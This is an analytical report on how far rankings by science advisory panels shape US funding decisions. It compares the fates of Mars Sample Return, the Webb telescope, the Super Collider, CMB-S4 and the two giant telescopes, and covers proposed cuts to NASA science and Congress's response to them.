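DOE officials credit the 2014 report with the 28% growth in particle physics funding between fiscal 2015 and 2019, but the growth alone is poor evidence that the panel attracted money. The budget of DOE's whole Office of Science, which also pays for fields such as materials science and fusion, rose by about 30% over the same period, from roughly $5.07 billion to $6.59 billion, so particle physics kept about the same share. The report may still have helped, since the field's budget had fallen from $797 million to $766 million the year before and might have fallen further without a plan.

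The 2023 report has had no obvious effect on the total either. Turner's figures imply that particle physics received 14.5% of the Office of Science's budget in fiscal 2023 and 15.0% in 2025. The President's request for 2026 would have cut the whole office by 14% and particle physics by 10%. The request doesn't look like a judgement against P5's plan, and the field's cut was probably smaller more because of its half-built projects than because of the ranking.

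A panel could also influence how an agency divides its money, even if the total stays the same. This influence is hard to detect because agencies and panels often want the same things. Of P5's priorities, DOE has most faithfully followed the first, finishing existing projects, but it had told the panel beforehand that it meant to do so. HEPAP's finding that the agencies closely followed the 2014 plan is also weak evidence of influence, since some of the projects in that plan had begun before the report.

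Cases in which an agency changed course are more informative, and DUNE is probably the best one. DOE already had plans for a US-led neutrino experiment when the 2014 P5 called for a new international collaboration to take it over. DOE's *HEP COV 2016 Report* (2016), an outside review, commended the department for forming that collaboration quickly. DOE might eventually have looked for foreign partners anyway to share the cost, but the panel's advice gave it a reason to start again with them. ASTAE is weaker evidence, because DOE agreed to the new fund but planned to use it first for experiments it was already studying.

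Researchers could test a panel's influence more directly by comparing the agency's private budget proposals before and after a report. If officials began asking for a project only after the panel ranked it, and kept asking when the White House budget office refused, the panel very likely influenced the agency. Researchers could also compare projects that narrowly made a list with ones that narrowly missed it. Both comparisons would be difficult for P5, which ranks only a few projects and keeps no record of how close its decisions were.

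DOE will have more freedom to start new projects when DUNE's construction payments end, in 2031 at the earliest. It has already asked a new advisory committee to rank facilities for 2026 to 2036 and to consider how they would support the Genesis Mission and other priorities of the administration. If DOE later built the third detector and joined a dark matter experiment, P5's supporters could argue that its ranking had survived several years of tight budgets. But if those projects were also on the new committee's list, it would be hard for researchers to tell which panel's advice DOE had followed.

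## When a top-ranked project outgrows its estimate

DOE could drop CMB-S4 cheaply because it had barely begun to pay for the project. The decision is harder when an agency has spent billions of dollars on a project and then learns that finishing it will cost far more than expected. NASA faced this decision with the James Webb Space Telescope and later with Mars Sample Return, a plan to bring Martian rock to laboratories on Earth. DOE faced it with the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas. Congress paid for the telescope until it was finished, stopped the collider, and in January 2026 withdrew its support for the existing Mars programme.

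### Mars Sample Return

In their 2011 survey, planetary scientists' top choice for a large mission was a Mars rover that would collect and store samples for later missions to fetch. The next survey's report, the National Academies' *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023), says the 2011 committee expected NASA to spread the work over two or even three decades to keep the annual cost down. NASA landed the rover, Perseverance, on Mars in February 2021.

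By then NASA had given up the slow schedule. In 2017 it proposed a "focused and rapid" campaign with the European Space Agency (ESA). A lander would receive the samples and launch them into orbit around Mars on a small rocket, and an ESA spacecraft would catch them and carry them to Earth. An independent board reviewed the plan in 2020 and considered it high-risk. It suggested more money, simpler management and launches in 2028 instead of 2026, but still advised NASA to go ahead.

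The next survey's committee agreed in its April 2022 report. It made completing the mission the "highest scientific priority" of NASA's robotic exploration, with "no increase or decrease in its current scope". It treated the mission as work already under way and ranked new large missions separately, with a Uranus orbiter and probe first. It adopted a cost of $5.3 billion, a figure that NASA had not previously made public, according to SpaceNews.

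Seventeen months after that estimate, in September 2023, a second independent board put the likely cost at $8 billion to $11 billion. The following April, NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, said that $11 billion was too expensive and that the new return date for the samples, 2040, was too late. He asked companies and NASA's own centres for cheaper designs.

In January 2025, Nelson presented two options. The first, using a landing system NASA had already tested, would cost $6.6 billion to $7.7 billion, and the second, using a commercial lander, would cost $5.8 billion to $7.1 billion, according to Live Science's *NASA's Mars Sample Return is dead*. Nelson was about to leave office and left the choice to the Trump administration (Smith, 2026, *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*).

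The new administration chose neither and in May 2025 proposed ending the mission, which it called grossly over budget, as the space journalist Leonard David reported. But a House subcommittee offered $300 million for the mission, partly because China plans to launch its own sample-return mission in 2028, according to *Mars Sample Return Gets a Lifeline from House Appropriators*.

The House and Senate dropped the money in their agreement for fiscal 2026, which "does not support the existing Mars Sample Return (MSR) program", according to Payload's *House Minibus Bill Would Kill Mars Sample Return*. The agreement instead provides $110 million for future Mars work, including landing systems that a later attempt could use. The House passed the bill by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Kiraly (2026), in *You just saved NASA's budget*. The passage about Mars is in the explanatory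 statement rather than the bill, but Kiraly notes that the bill made the statement binding on agencies.

Congress had rejected almost all the other cuts to NASA that the White House wanted, so the mission's cancellation was not part of a broader cutback in space science. *Experts push back against cancellation of NASA's Mars sample return project* reports that Victoria Hamilton, who chairs NASA's forum of Mars scientists, thought the decision amounted to the country admitting it wasn't up to the task.

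Perseverance had collected at least 33 samples by then. NASA had spent $2 billion on the effort to retrieve them, according to congressional testimony by Jared Isaacman, its current administrator. He also said the previous administration had cancelled the mission, but Nelson had only paused it and looked for a cheaper design.

### The Senate's proposal to move the mission

In November 2026, the Senate subcommittee that funds NASA proposed a different justification for the mission, namely that it would test technology astronauts will need. Smith's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026) reports that the subcommittee wants NASA to make sample return part of its Moon-to-Mars programme, "as a proving ground for human exploration rather than as a standalone science mission".

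Scientists had already made a similar case. Hamilton argued in January that the samples could save billions of dollars on human missions by showing engineers which hazards to plan for. According to *NASA kick-starts a fresh push to bring Mars samples home*, Bruce Jakosky of the University of Colorado told a meeting of Mars scientists in November that the samples would help identify chemicals and dust that could harm astronauts.

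If the human exploration budget paid for the mission, its cost would no longer threaten other planetary missions. But the mission would then depend on the schedule for sending people to Mars, and its managers might care more about testing the rocket successfully than about which rocks it brought back. A robotic mission can also help astronauts prepare only if it returns well before they leave.

The House Appropriations Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 instead includes $300 million for Mars exploration, with an emphasis on a helicopter mission called Skyfall, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. Four senators had asked for at least $400 million for the Mars account that now holds the $110 million, Foust reported in *Senators seek increased funding for NASA Mars missions*.

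Congress is unlikely to settle the matter soon. In *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026), the Planetary Society expects the new Congress, which meets in January, to make the decision. In early December, the White House was preparing for stopgap funding to last until 31 March 2027, according to Akin. A new NASA team will start in January and spend a year looking for other ways to retrieve the samples. Its final report is due in the winter of 2027–28, about two years after Congress dropped the old programme.

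### What the planetary survey's rules allowed

The 2022 survey committee anticipated that the mission's cost might grow, and set two limits:

1. The total cost should not rise 20% or more above $5.3 billion, which means it should stay below about $6.4 billion.
2. The mission should not take more than about 35% of NASA's planetary science budget in any year.

If the mission passed either limit, the National Academies wanted NASA to "work with the Administration and Congress to secure a budget augmentation". The Planetary Society's *Mars Sample Return in context* describes the 35% figure as a maximum. The committee's wording is looser, since exceeding 35% would be a reason to seek more money and not necessarily to stop.

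The limits were fairly generous. Mars had received about 25% to 35% of the planetary budget each year for three decades. The committee's plan gave it about 20% over the new decade, including sample return, so a 20% overrun would still have left Mars with no more than its usual share. But the committee did not want other missions to pay for the overrun. It had already cut the rest of the Mars programme to a low level and did not think further cuts there could cover a large increase. It also expected delays to raise the total cost.

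The committee had therefore advised against reducing the mission's scope, slowing it down or taking money from other missions, which left a bigger budget as the only remedy. If the mission cost $11 billion, the overrun would be $5.7 billion, more than twice the $2.5 billion that the House committee proposed for all planetary science in fiscal 2027. NASA's cheaper designs would still have cost more than the survey's figure, by 25% to 45% with the tested landing system and by 9% to 34% with the commercial lander. The commercial option might therefore have stayed within the 20% limit.

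NASA could not have made up the difference by spending up to the second limit. With a planetary budget of $2.5 billion, 35% is $875 million a year. An $11 billion mission on which NASA has already spent $2 billion would need another $9 billion, which would take just over ten years at that rate. A $7 billion version would take nearly six years, or longer if the new design could not use all of the earlier work.

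The committee did not say what to do if the government refused to provide more money. In the 2011 survey, the previous committee had told NASA to fly the sample-collecting rover only if it cost no more than about $2.5 billion, and otherwise to defer or cancel it. A similar rule in 2022 would have shown whether planetary scientists preferred a delayed mission, a smaller one or none at all.

The Senate Appropriations Committee treated the survey's $5.3 billion as a limit, though the planetary scientists had used it as a starting point for asking for more money. In July 2023, before the second review had reported, the committee proposed $300 million for the mission instead of the $949 million NASA had requested. It threatened to cancel the mission if NASA couldn't fit it within the $5.3 billion or find a way to rework it.

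Congress overrode the panel in the sense that it dropped a ranked project whose scientific merit had not changed. Isaacman has called returning the samples potentially one of the most important scientific achievements in history. But Congress did not break the survey's rule on costs. The White House came closer to breaking it, because the rule called for NASA to seek more money with the administration's help, and the administration asked to end the mission.

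Congress then had to choose between finishing the mission and protecting the balance of planetary science, both of which the committee wanted. It chose balance, and the Senate subcommittee now wants to start the Uranus mission, which the committee ranked first among new large missions. But the survey didn't require Congress to abandon the cheaper designs. Congress could have paid for another year of work on them, as the House subcommittee had proposed, and waited for NASA to choose one.

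### The James Webb Space Telescope

When astronomers made the Webb telescope their top-ranked large project in 2001, they expected it to cost NASA about $1 billion. By 2009, NASA had committed to a cost of about $5 billion and a launch in 2014.

Senator Barbara Mikulski of Maryland then asked for an independent review. In November 2010, a panel led by John Casani of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported that Webb would cost at least $6.5 billion and launch no earlier than September 2015. The panel found that the engineers were doing good work, but that NASA had approved a budget that left out likely costs and held too little money in reserve. Managers had then postponed work to stay within each year's budget, which raised the total cost.

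In July 2011, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cancelled the telescope, on which NASA had already spent about $3 billion. The committee cited poor management and billions of dollars in overruns. The full House never voted on that version of the bill. While Congress negotiated, NASA produced a new plan to launch in 2018 at a cost of $8.8 billion, including five years of operations.

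The final law gave Webb about $530 million for fiscal 2012 and capped its development cost at $8 billion. The House passed the law by 298 to 121 and the Senate by 70 to 30. About four months after the House committee tried to stop the project, Congress had agreed to pay far more than the review's minimum.

The $8 billion limit didn't hold either. NASA announced in 2018 that it would exceed the limit, and Congress raised it the following year. Webb launched on 25 December 2021, and its total cost to NASA was about $9.7 billion, nearly ten times the 2001 figure. (Inflation accounts for some of that, and the early estimate covered a much less developed design.)

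In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee applauds NASA for Webb's success. A page later, it says it is "extremely concerned" about persistent overruns and requires agencies to report any above 10%.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

Particle physicists wanted the Superconducting Super Collider to find the Higgs boson and look for physics beyond it. In 1983, the High Energy Physics Advisory Panel (HEPAP) recommended that the Department of Energy (DOE) start work on the collider and give up a partly built accelerator at Brookhaven.

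A design group estimated the collider's cost at about $3 billion in 1986. President Reagan approved it the next year, and in 1988 DOE chose a site near Waxahachie, Texas, for its 87 km ring. By 1991, the official estimate had reached $8.25 billion, partly because physicists had redesigned the magnets to make the machine more reliable. By 1993, estimates had passed $10 billion.

Unlike the Mars mission and Webb, the collider had to survive several votes on its own:

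- In June 1992, the House voted to end it by 232 to 181, but the Senate rescued it.
- In June 1993, the House voted to end it again, by 280 to 150.
- In September 1993, the Senate voted to keep it, by 57 to 42.
- In October 1993, the House rejected a compromise that would have continued the project, by 282 to 143.

After the last vote, negotiators agreed to use the collider's $640 million for that year to shut it down. Workers had dug about 23 km of tunnel, and the project had spent about $2 billion, including money from Texas. CERN later built the Large Hadron Collider in an existing tunnel, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

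### Why Webb survived and the others didn't

| | Mars Sample Return | Webb telescope | Super Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early estimate | $5.3 billion (2022) | $1 billion (2001) | $3 billion (1986) |
| Estimate when Congress decided | Up to $11 billion, or $5.8–7.7 billion for cheaper designs | $8.8 billion | Over $10 billion |
| Already spent | $2 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| Deciding votes | House 397–28, Senate 82–15 | House 298–121, Senate 70–30 | House 282–143 |
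| What members voted on | A package of spending bills | A package of spending bills | The collider itself |
| Result | Existing programme dropped | Launched in 2021 | Cancelled |

Cost growth alone can't explain the results, because Webb's estimate had grown the most proportionally. The figures are in dollars of different years, but inflation is far too small to change that. The large majorities for the Mars and Webb bills are weak evidence of how much support either project had, because a member who wanted to save the Mars mission might still have voted for a bill that protected the rest of NASA.

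**Stage of completion** is an explanation that fits all three cases. By July 2011, NASA had spent about a third of Webb's new total, and engineers had finished polishing the telescope's mirrors. Spending on the Super Collider had reached less than a fifth of its expected cost, and about three-quarters of its main tunnel was still undug. Spending on the Mars mission was also less than a fifth of the $11 billion estimate, and NASA had not settled on a design for the lander.

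Congress can't get back money already spent, so the decision to continue a project should depend on how much it still needs and how likely it is to work. Webb needed about $5.8 billion more in 2011. The cheaper Mars designs needed roughly $4 billion to $6 billion more, if the $2 billion already spent counted towards them. Webb probably had the advantage because its most difficult parts already existed, so legislators could be more confident that the money would produce a working telescope. Perseverance had finished its part of the Mars mission, but the mission also required launching a rocket from another planet, which nobody had ever done.

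Foreign partners may have helped save Webb. ESA was providing its rocket and some of its instruments, and Canada was providing another instrument and the guidance sensor. DOE had hoped other countries would contribute more than $1 billion to the Super Collider, but few made firm offers, and Japan never committed the large sum DOE wanted. Having a foreign partner didn't save the Mars mission, however, for which ESA was building the spacecraft that would carry the samples home.

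Mikulski, who championed Webb, chaired the Senate subcommittee that wrote NASA's budget. Her state was home to NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which managed the project, and the Baltimore institute that operates the telescope. The Mars mission has had no supporter in a comparable position. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which led NASA's work on sample return, is in California. Both of that state's senators, Adam Schiff and Alex Padilla, signed the letter asking for more Mars money, but neither runs the subcommittee.

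A powerful senator can't always save a project. J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who chaired the subcommittee that funded DOE, strongly supported the Super Collider, and the Senate repeatedly voted with him. But he couldn't control the House, where members from states that had lost the competition to host the collider had little reason to vote for a project in Texas. Webb's opponents in the House had won only a committee vote, so their leaders could trade the cancellation away in negotiations.

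All three projects threatened other research. SpaceNews reported that NASA had warned of rising costs for Mars Sample Return in a budget proposal, and other planetary scientists had reason to worry about their own missions. Kiraly and Dreier (2024) warned that without early action NASA would launch fewer planetary missions over the decade than it otherwise could.

Webb also delayed other telescopes, but NASA spread the cost. It moved Webb out of the astrophysics division's budget and planned to take about half of the extra money for the next few years from outside its science programmes. The planetary survey later asked for a similar arrangement. The Mars mission never got one, though the Senate's proposal to make it part of human exploration might now provide it.

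Physicists disagreed about the Super Collider. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied the physics of solids, told Congress that the collider was not worth its cost compared with other research. HEPAP, the particle physicists' panel, supported the project but did not represent the rest of physics. Astronomers complained about Webb's cost but mostly defended the telescope in 2011. Planetary scientists had also endorsed the Mars mission, but they left room for disagreement by insisting in their survey that it should not damage other work.

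Disagreement among scientists gives legislators a respectable reason to vote against a project, but it may not have decided the Super Collider's fate. Many legislators wanted to reduce the federal deficit in 1993. That June, the House saved the space station by a single vote, then voted the next day to end the collider. Some members may have decided that the country could not afford both projects.

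The best single explanation for Webb's survival is how far along it was, followed by NASA's ability to make others share the extra cost. Mikulski probably helped with both, since she could give NASA time to produce a new plan and then defend that plan in negotiations.

### What three cases can't prove

Three projects are too few to test five explanations. Even if each factor were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most three. Only Webb survived, so anything unique to Webb could appear to explain its survival. The factors also affect one another. For example, a champion can keep a project going until it is nearly finished, and a nearly finished project attracts champions.

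The three cases also can't show whether a high ranking protects a project, because all three had their field's backing. Researchers would need to compare them with similar projects that no panel had recommended. A better study would cover every American science project above $1 billion whose estimate had at least doubled, and record its ranking and how much work remained when the new estimate appeared. It would include less famous projects that agencies quietly reduced or finished late, which people tend to forget when they draw lessons from dramatic cancellations.

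The results also don't show that Congress chose well. Webb has made important discoveries, but nobody knows what astronomers would have learned from the missions it delayed. Perseverance's samples may contain evidence of ancient life, but scientists can't be sure until a mission brings them to Earth.

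## When the budget falls short of the plan

In July 2025, DOE and NSF ended CMB-S4, which P5 had ranked first among new projects in 2023. Congress never voted on the project, and none of its telescopes had been built. P5 had also recommended it in 2014 under every budget scenario, and the 2020 astronomy survey had urged both agencies to pursue it. That survey's top ground-based priority was a programme with two giant telescopes, but NSF's spending limit would cover the agency's share of only one.

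### What CMB-S4 was for

The cosmic microwave background is faint radiation left over from the early universe. Many cosmologists think the universe expanded enormously in its first instant, an event they call inflation. Inflation would have produced gravitational waves that left a swirling pattern in the radiation. CMB-S4's main aim was to find this pattern or rule out the most natural theories of inflation.

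Physicists describe the strength of those waves with a number called r. When they proposed the project in 2013, they wanted to improve their sensitivity to r from about 0.1 to about 0.001, according to *CMB-S4*, a history by the project's former director (Strait, 2025). They planned to study a small patch of sky closely from the South Pole, where the air is dry and stable and the same patch is always in view. Telescopes in Chile would survey a much larger area.

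P5's 2014 report estimated the project's cost at $50 million to $200 million. By 2025 the estimate had risen to $900 million, which DOE and NSF would have split roughly equally.

### From endorsement to shutdown

DOE took five years to agree formally that the country needed the project, a step called CD-0, which it approved in 2019. It chose Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to lead the work in 2020. NSF never took the equivalent step. It paid for development through grants to the University of Chicago but didn't name a lead institution.

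The team presented its first complete plan in November 2021. Two months later, NSF's polar office said the South Pole station couldn't accommodate all of it, and DOE postponed its own review. In April 2022, NSF told researchers that projects it had already funded and repairs it could no longer put off would fill the station until late in the decade.

Strait says NSF never told the team what limits a smaller design would have to meet. The team halved the number of small telescopes at the Pole anyway and presented the result in December 2022. Neither agency formally responded.

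| Plan | Telescopes at the South Pole | Telescopes in Chile |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18 small, 1 large | 2 large |
| November 2023 | 9 small, 1 large | 2 large |
| June 2025 | None | 6 small, 1 large |

Reviewers thought the 2023 plan was nearly ready for DOE's next approval, and P5 published its ranking a month later. But in May 2024, NSF declined to move CMB-S4 into its design stage because it had to repair the South Pole station first. *NSF Delays Cosmic Microwave Background Experiment* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that snow had built up around the station's buildings and begun to bend their steel supports. The pandemic had also delayed new lodging at McMurdo, the American base on the Antarctic coast, which limited how many people NSF could send to the Pole. In the same week as NSF's decision, a HEPAP report on facilities rated CMB-S4 "ready to initiate construction".

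That September, the agencies asked for a plan with no significant new equipment at the Pole. The team delivered one on 4 June 2025. It would cost about $400 million and rely on sharing data with existing telescopes at both sites. John Carlstrom, who led the project, hoped the new telescopes could start observing as early as 2032 and produce combined results around 2040, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Just Axed Its Boldest Cosmology Experiment in Generations*. The agencies withdrew their support about five weeks after receiving the plan.

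Their joint statement, which the CMB-S4 website reproduces in full, gives no reason. In it, they promise to explore what researchers could learn from "limited upgrades to existing experiments". DOE told Scientific American that it was looking at near-term upgrades at the South Pole and in Chile. Kevin Huffenberger, a spokesperson for the collaboration, argues in *CMB-S4's untapped science potential* (2025) that the full scientific programme needs new instruments, even if the existing experiments are upgraded.

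### Was the project in trouble before 2025?

The agencies ended CMB-S4 six months into a new administration that wanted deep cuts to science. Mitch Ambrose, who runs science policy news at the American Institute of Physics, points to a longer history of trouble in Antarctica rather than the election. In 2011, the White House and NSF set up a panel on the American research stations there, which reported that forklifts fell through a warehouse floor and that gaps in buildings let in snow.

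The dates mostly support Ambrose. NSF's polar office objected to the full design three years before the change of administration, and NSF refused the smaller design eight months before it. Whatever the election result, the station would still have been sinking into the snow and short of beds. The South Pole version of the project was therefore probably no longer viable by May 2024.

The Chile version is harder to judge. The agencies were interested enough to ask for it in September 2024, but when it arrived, NSF had just published a budget request that would cut the agency's funding by 57%. Carlstrom says the agencies had warned the team that it was a bad time to start big projects. If budgets had looked better, the agencies might at least have considered the plan for more than five weeks.

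The scientific case for CMB-S4 had also weakened. Strait writes that the existing experiments could get within a factor of about two of its original goals if they kept to their plans and coordinated their work. DOE official Bryan Field told physicists that the agencies had weighed the project's costs against its benefits. Strait infers that they didn't think a factor of two was worth $400 million.

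Congress later rejected most of the proposed cut to NSF, but the agencies still didn't revive CMB-S4. This suggests the threatened cut wasn't the only reason for ending it, though by then the team had been shutting the project down for months and would have found it hard to restart.

The Chile decision is therefore only partly an override. The project had become less valuable by the time the agencies dropped it, but largely because it had taken so long. Carlstrom had expected to be observing by 2020.

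### Two giant telescopes and a limit of $1.6 billion

The Giant Magellan Telescope and the Thirty Meter Telescope would each collect far more light than any existing American telescope. Universities and foreign partners started both projects and have already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on each. The 2020 survey's top priority for ground-based astronomy was a single programme combining the two telescopes with an NSF centre that would help astronomers use them.

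The survey also advised NSF to spend no more than $1.6 billion on the programme. The National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies, later recommended the same limit. But each project now needs $1.6 billion from NSF, according to NSF's *US ELT External Evaluation Panel Report* (2024).

| | Giant Magellan | Thirty Meter |
|---|---|---|
| Main mirror | 25.4 m | 30 m |
| Site | Las Campanas, Chile | Mauna Kea, Hawaii (preferred) |
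| Total cost | $2.6 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Partners' commitments in 2024 | $850 million | $1.7 billion |
| Needed from NSF | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Cost of final design | $103 million | $144 million |

NSF can't solve the problem by giving each project $800 million, because neither has partners who could cover the rest. Even with the full $1.6 billion, the Thirty Meter Telescope would be $600 million short of its total cost on these figures. (The evaluation panel puts the gap at $300 million, which doesn't match its own total.)

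The survey had recommended the programme as a whole, without ranking one telescope above the other. In 2024, NSF's director asked five outside experts whether to advance either, both or neither to final design, the last stage before construction. They thought both would be ready once NSF and the partners agreed how to govern them, and advised the director to give both a chance, which left the choice to NSF. They also warned that paying for either one would seriously harm other projects unless Congress provided more money.

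In Chile, the Giant Magellan would see the same sky as the larger telescope that Europe is already building there. The Thirty Meter Telescope would be in the northern hemisphere and could see the roughly 20% of the sky that isn't visible from Chile, so an agency that wanted to cover the whole sky would have reason to prefer it. An agency worried about delays would prefer the Giant Magellan, whose site has no permit problems. Many Native Hawaiians oppose building the Thirty Meter Telescope on Mauna Kea, and the experts considered the project's plan for losing access to the mountain inadequate.

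In its May 2025 budget request, NSF advanced the Giant Magellan Telescope to final design and ruled out further money for the Thirty Meter Telescope, as AIP's *The Week of June 2, 2025* (2025) reported. NSF didn't promise to request construction money for either.

Spain and the European Investment Bank were willing to put up as much as €1 billion to build the Thirty Meter Telescope on La Palma in the Canary Islands, according to ABC Color's *El Telescopio de Treinta Metros no será instalado en la isla española* (2026). In September 2026, the project told Spain that the telescope's partners couldn't reach the consensus they needed to accept the offer. In October, Valentín Martínez Pillet, who directs the Canaries' astrophysics institute, said he didn't think anyone would ever build the telescope, Infobae's *Instituto de Astrofísica de Canarias* (2026) reported.

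His prediction soon looked less certain. In November, the University of Hawaiʻi's regents changed their plan for Mauna Kea to favour reusing existing observatory sites, while keeping a limit of nine working observatories by the end of 2033 (UH News, *UH regents amend Maunakea Master Plan to prioritize reuse of observatory sites*, 2026). Dayton's *Thirty Meter Telescope Gets New Life With Hawaiʻi Regents' Vote* (2026) describes this as a new path for the telescope that could also bring more protests.

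On 2 December, NSF reversed its earlier decision and advanced the Thirty Meter Telescope to final design too. According to EconoTimes' *NSF Advances Thirty-Meter Telescope Project to Final Design Phase*, the project must pass quarterly checks to stay in that phase, and finishing the design won't guarantee construction. The Giant Magellan is further ahead. *This giant telescope could discover habitable exoplanets and secrets of our universe* reports that its president, Daniel Jaffe, hopes to finish the design by mid-2027 and begin full construction in fiscal 2028.

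So NSF again has two candidates and, unless the limit has risen, money for only one. Delaying the choice gives the Hawaiian project time to settle its site. But the 2024 experts noted that NSF had eventually built every project it let into final design, so astronomers who support either telescope may now reasonably expect it to be built.

### What a ranking doesn't secure

P5 and the astronomers could compare the scientific value of their projects, but they had no control over several other things the projects needed.

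CMB-S4 needed space, power and beds at the South Pole station, which it would have shared with many other projects. P5 can rank CMB-S4 only against other physics experiments, not against the need for safe buildings. NSF had a good argument for repairing the station first, because the existing microwave telescopes there also depend on it. The giant telescopes have a similar problem on Mauna Kea, where the limit on observatories applies no matter how highly astronomers rank a new one.

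CMB-S4 also needed two agencies to agree. Strait counts three NSF divisions that had to support it, in addition to DOE's particle physics office, and thinks nobody took responsibility for it. If each of the four offices had an 80% chance of approving the project in time, and their decisions were independent, the chance of all four approving it would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Their decisions weren't independent, but that could make matters worse. DOE's review stopped when NSF's polar office objected in January 2022.

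The project had good reasons to involve both agencies. NSF runs the South Pole station, and DOE's laboratories could help produce the detectors the project needed, at more than five times the scale of any earlier experiment of its kind. The two agencies also built the Rubin Observatory together, which shows that a joint project can work. But a high rank from a panel doesn't make either agency responsible for a joint project's success.

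Private and foreign partners can cause the same difficulty. Spain offered the Thirty Meter Telescope up to €1 billion, more than half of what the project needed from the US government. But the money was for building on La Palma, and the project's partners couldn't agree to accept it.

Finally, each project needed room in a budget that was already full. NSF pays for large facilities from a construction account that averaged $187 million a year over the decade before the 2024 review. One giant telescope would need more than $200 million a year for at least five years. The Antarctic repairs draw on the same account, so NSF was in effect choosing between repairing the station and building something new. For fiscal 2026, NSF requested $251 million for the account, $201 million of it for a computing centre in Texas. DOE also had little room, because it was still paying for DUNE and other projects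 that P5 had told it to finish first.

Final design raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because NSF would pay for it from the account that funds astronomers' research grants. For fiscal 2025, NSF requested $79 million for those grants, less than the cost of designing either telescope.

### Did the agencies ignore the field?

Supporters of CMB-S4 can reasonably complain that the agencies acted too slowly. DOE took five years to recognise the need for a project that P5 wanted under any budget. NSF never recognised the need, even though panels kept endorsing the project, and left the team to guess how much equipment the station could take. In 2023, another advisory committee warned that coordination between the agencies was critical to the project's success. Faster decisions might have got telescopes working before the existing experiments caught up.

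This is evidence that the agencies handled the project badly, but not good evidence that they ignored the panels. They paid for years of design work and twice let the team come back with a smaller plan. NSF advanced the Giant Magellan in the same budget request in which it proposed cutting its own funding by more than half. An agency with no interest in the astronomers' ranking could easily have dropped both telescopes.

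The field wasn't entirely united behind CMB-S4 either. Strait writes that the leaders of existing experiments seemed to care more about those experiments than about CMB-S4, and that supporters of the South Pole and Chile sites remained intense rivals. This is his personal view, and he had reason to spread the blame beyond his own team. Still, cosmologists who kept their own experiments going were probably wise, since the agencies now support those experiments.

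### Or did the panels ask for too much?

The figures give more support to this view. CMB-S4's later cost was at least four and a half times what P5 expected in 2014. Nobody knows whether that panel would have recommended a $900 million project under every budget. By 2023, P5 had a much better idea of the cost, but it still gave its top ranking to a design that depended on the South Pole, 20 months after NSF had declared the station there full. In P5's defence, NSF hadn't yet rejected the smaller design.

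One giant telescope and half of CMB-S4 would have cost NSF about $2.05 billion. The table shows how many years of the agency's entire construction account that would take.

| Yearly construction account | One telescope and half of CMB-S4 | Both telescopes and half of CMB-S4 |
|---|---|---|
| $187 million (ten-year average) | 11 years | 20 years |
| $300 million (fiscal 2025 request) | 7 years | 12 years |
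| $500 million (NSF's hope for fiscal 2030) | 4 years | 7 years |

At the average funding level, even the smaller combination wouldn't fit in a decade. Astronomers and physicists also wanted NSF to help pay for a new radio telescope array, a gravitational-wave detector and IceCube-Gen2. At $500 million a year, most of the list looks possible. The panels were therefore planning for a budget that Congress had encouraged but not provided. The 2024 experts complained that Congress had repeatedly authorised more money for NSF without appropriating it.

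A lack of money explains what happened to the telescopes better than it explains the end of CMB-S4. If the agencies had split the $400 million Chile plan equally and spread it over eight years, each would have paid $25 million a year, about 2% of DOE's particle physics budget. DOE could have found the money by cutting something else, so its decision was partly a judgement that CMB-S4 was no longer worth the cost.

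Money also doesn't fully explain why NSF turned down the Thirty Meter Telescope in 2025 and advanced it 18 months later. In between, the project worked on NSF's concerns about its engineering, finances and governance, and its prospects of getting a site improved. NSF may have been waiting for this progress. But if both telescopes finish their designs and ask for construction money, NSF will again face the problem of how to afford them.

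## When an administration or Congress sets other priorities

NSF's construction budget was too small for two giant telescopes under any President. The threat to NASA's science budget, by contrast, came from the White House, which asked Congress in two successive years to cut that budget by nearly half. The administration also closed many of the committees through which scientists advise the government, including HEPAP, which set up P5.

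### The two requests

For fiscal 2026, the White House requested $3.9 billion for NASA's science programmes, 47% less than the year before. NASA drew up plans to shut down 19 missions already in flight, according to Kiraly, who handles government relations for the Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration. For fiscal 2027, the White House requested almost the same amount, 46% less than Congress had just provided. It requested 9% more for human exploration.

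The White House said the 2027 cut would end "over 40 low-priority" science missions, but named only a handful in its request. In *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, Dreier (2026) compared that request with the previous year's and counted 53 missions that had probably lost their funding. Of these, 17 study the Sun and its effects, 16 study the Earth, and ten each are in planetary science and astrophysics. The count is an estimate, because NASA did not confirm it and may have moved some missions into larger budget lines.

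Missions that could help astronauts on the Moon or Mars mostly kept their funding, as did three large missions close to launch. Several climate-monitoring satellites and every mission to Venus lost theirs. Dreier, who runs the Planetary Society's space policy work, traces cuts of this size to a 2022 proposal by Russ Vought, who now directs the White House budget office. If he is right, officials chose the total first and then looked for missions to remove, so "low-priority" may partly mean that a mission did not fit within that total.

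NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told Congress in April 2026 that NASA hadn't cancelled anything yet and that many missions still in formulation "could be done better, faster, and at lower cost", MeriTalk reported. Representative Madeleine Dean replied that NASA should have discussed such changes with Congress first.

Isaacman's argument is reasonable for missions that haven't been built, since several of NASA's large missions have cost far more than planned. But nearly half of the 53 missions have completed their original work and are still collecting data, and NASA can't save money by redesigning a spacecraft already in space. There may also be a limit to how cheap a good mission can be. The Planetary Society reviewed the output of every NASA science mission launched since 1980 and found that very small projects had produced relatively little high-impact science, while mid-cost ones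 had done very well. The group opposes the cuts, so an independent check would be useful.

### What Congress did

Congress gave NASA science $7.25 billion for fiscal 2026, only 1% less than the year before. Kiraly lists 21 missions and programmes that the White House wanted to cancel, and Congress funded 20 of them. It also required NASA to spend "no less than" the stated amount on each science division, to stop the administration from withholding the money.

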